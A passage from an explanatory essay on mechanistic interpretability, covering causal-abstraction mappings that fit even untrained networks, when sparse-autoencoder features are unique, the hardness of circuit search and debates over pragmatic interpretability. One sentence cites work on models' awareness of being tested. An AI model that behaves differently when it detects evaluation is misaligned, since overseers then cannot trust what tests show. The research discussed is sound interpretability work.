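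Yavuz also found that a group of neurons can affect an answer without containing information specific to the question. In questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from a question about a different country made almost no difference. The lead depended on these neurons being near their usual values, whichever country the question was about.

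### Mappings that fit anything

When researchers map a network's activations to an algorithm's steps, they usually consider only individual units or directions in activation space. The general definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, and a network might store information in a more complicated way.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction almost any algorithm matches almost any network that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that a suitable activation in any layer can produce any output, and that the network has enough units to match the algorithm's steps in order.

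Suppose a network's activation in one layer is 3.1 for the input (0, 0), 0.2 for (0, 1), 7.7 for (1, 0) and 5.0 for (1, 1). Because the four values differ, the mapping can identify the input from the activation and assign that activation the intermediate result the chosen algorithm requires. After an intervention, the mapping can select an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The network then matches the algorithm perfectly, but only because the algorithm is built into the mapping.

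The proof shows that such a mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. So the researchers trained flexible mappings and tested them on new examples. On the sentences with two names, these mappings achieved near-perfect matches even with Pythia models whose weights were still random and which could not do the task at all. Passing interchange interventions is therefore not enough to show that a network uses an algorithm, unless the mapping is also restricted.

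Training affected how complicated the mapping had to be. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer mapping worked at every stage of training, but a linear one came close only when training was complete. This suggests comparing the simplest mapping that works for a trained network with the simplest that works for an untrained one. Sutter and colleagues doubt that there is a principled way to choose between a simple mapping that fits fairly well and a complicated one that fits perfectly.

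### When linear features are unique

Restricting the mapping can do more than prevent absurd matches. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that a network's features are unique if its activations meet three conditions:

1. Every activation is a sum of at most K feature directions, each in a positive amount, chosen from a list of M.
2. The directions are different enough for someone to work out from the activation which features are present, and how strongly.
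3. The inputs include every combination of K features, in sufficiently varied strengths.

Any other list of M directions that reproduces every activation, using at most K at a time, must then be the same list in a different order. No list can reproduce every activation with fewer than K directions per input, and a shorter list would need at least 2K directions on some inputs. The theorem does not rule out longer lists that use K or more directions at a time.

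The earlier example of three features stored in two units illustrates the idea when only one feature is present at a time. Every activation then lies on one of three lines from the centre, 120 degrees apart. Describing each activation with a single direction requires those three directions. Using the two units instead would require only two directions, but describing feature B or C would then take two numbers rather than one.

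Real features may not meet the third condition. If a feature for jazz is active only when a feature for music is, the jazz direction can absorb part of the music direction without affecting when either feature is active. The theorem also doesn't prove that any network has the required features. Peng and colleagues tested some of its consequences by training sparse autoencoders of different sizes on two models that turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison. About 70 per cent of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 features had close matches in all five larger ones. Between 26 and 59 per cent had matches in an autoencoder trained on different text, compared with at most 15 per cent for a standard statistical method.

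This is evidence that many features do not depend on the tool used to find them, although a large minority failed even the easier test. Unique features would not guarantee a unique circuit either. Two researchers could agree on every feature in GPT-2 and still disagree about which connections between those features matter for completing a sentence.

### The difficulty of searching for circuits

Even if a network has one best circuit, finding it may be impractical. GPT-2's edges form more than 10⁹⁷⁸⁰ possible subsets, so no computer could check them all. But a problem with many possible answers can still be easy. A person can sort twenty playing cards in a minute, even though the cards have more than two quintillion possible orders.

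Complexity theory can help show whether a cleverer method could avoid checking every case. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham to support the claim that listing all the circuits in a complex model is intractable, and suggest that this kind of difficulty may set fundamental limits on interpretability. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) examines the related problem of finding a small set of inputs that is enough to settle a classifier's decision with a given probability. It proves that this problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

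Approximating the smallest set is also hard. For d inputs and any α above zero, no efficient method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest unless every problem in NP has an efficient solution, which most computer scientists doubt. With 1,000 inputs and α = 0.1, the factor is about 500.

These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that works for every possible classifier, but the hard cases may look nothing like trained networks. The results also don't prevent researchers from finding a useful circuit that isn't the smallest, or from proving something about a particular circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, and He and colleagues certified claims about particular sets of attention heads. Worst-case hardness also has no bearing on uniqueness, because a problem can have one solution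 that is hard to find or many that are easy to find.

### Accepting several explanations

One response is to accept several explanations if each predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which use different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists can understand a pendulum even though they have two ways to describe it.

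This is reasonable when someone wants to fix a fault or predict an error, but less reasonable when they want to show that a network does not do something. Suppose a bank finds a circuit that reproduces its model's lending decisions from income alone. If another circuit in the same network reproduces them from postcodes, the first circuit is not evidence that postcodes play no part. Similarly, a developer who disables one circuit for a dangerous skill may leave another that works just as well.

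Those who need a single answer can apply stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation, and it seems arbitrary to reject another because it has one extra unit. They prefer explanations that account for the whole network, including the parts outside the circuit. In the four-unit example, this test would reject both pairs as complete explanations, because neither accounts for the other. Mahale suggests that analysts report what share of defensible analyses support a claim. His most lenient standard is 80 per cent, about twice the share that supported the most common statement.

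In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed putting practical results first, having largely moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends checking progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal, and trying simple methods such as prompting and probing before developing complex ones. In a talk summarised as *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on work at Anthropic on models' awareness of being tested, in which the simple method of steering activations had worked better than complex methods.

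*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that, under this approach, researchers would have to beat methods that never look inside a model, so the work that survives would be whatever scores well rather than what produces understanding. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them.

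An advantage of the practical approach is that a proxy task can show a method to be useless, however elegant its explanations are. But if two incompatible accounts of a network do equally well on the task, the score gives no reason to prefer either. The team would need another task for which the accounts predict different results, and to find one, they would have to treat both accounts as possible descriptions of the mechanism.
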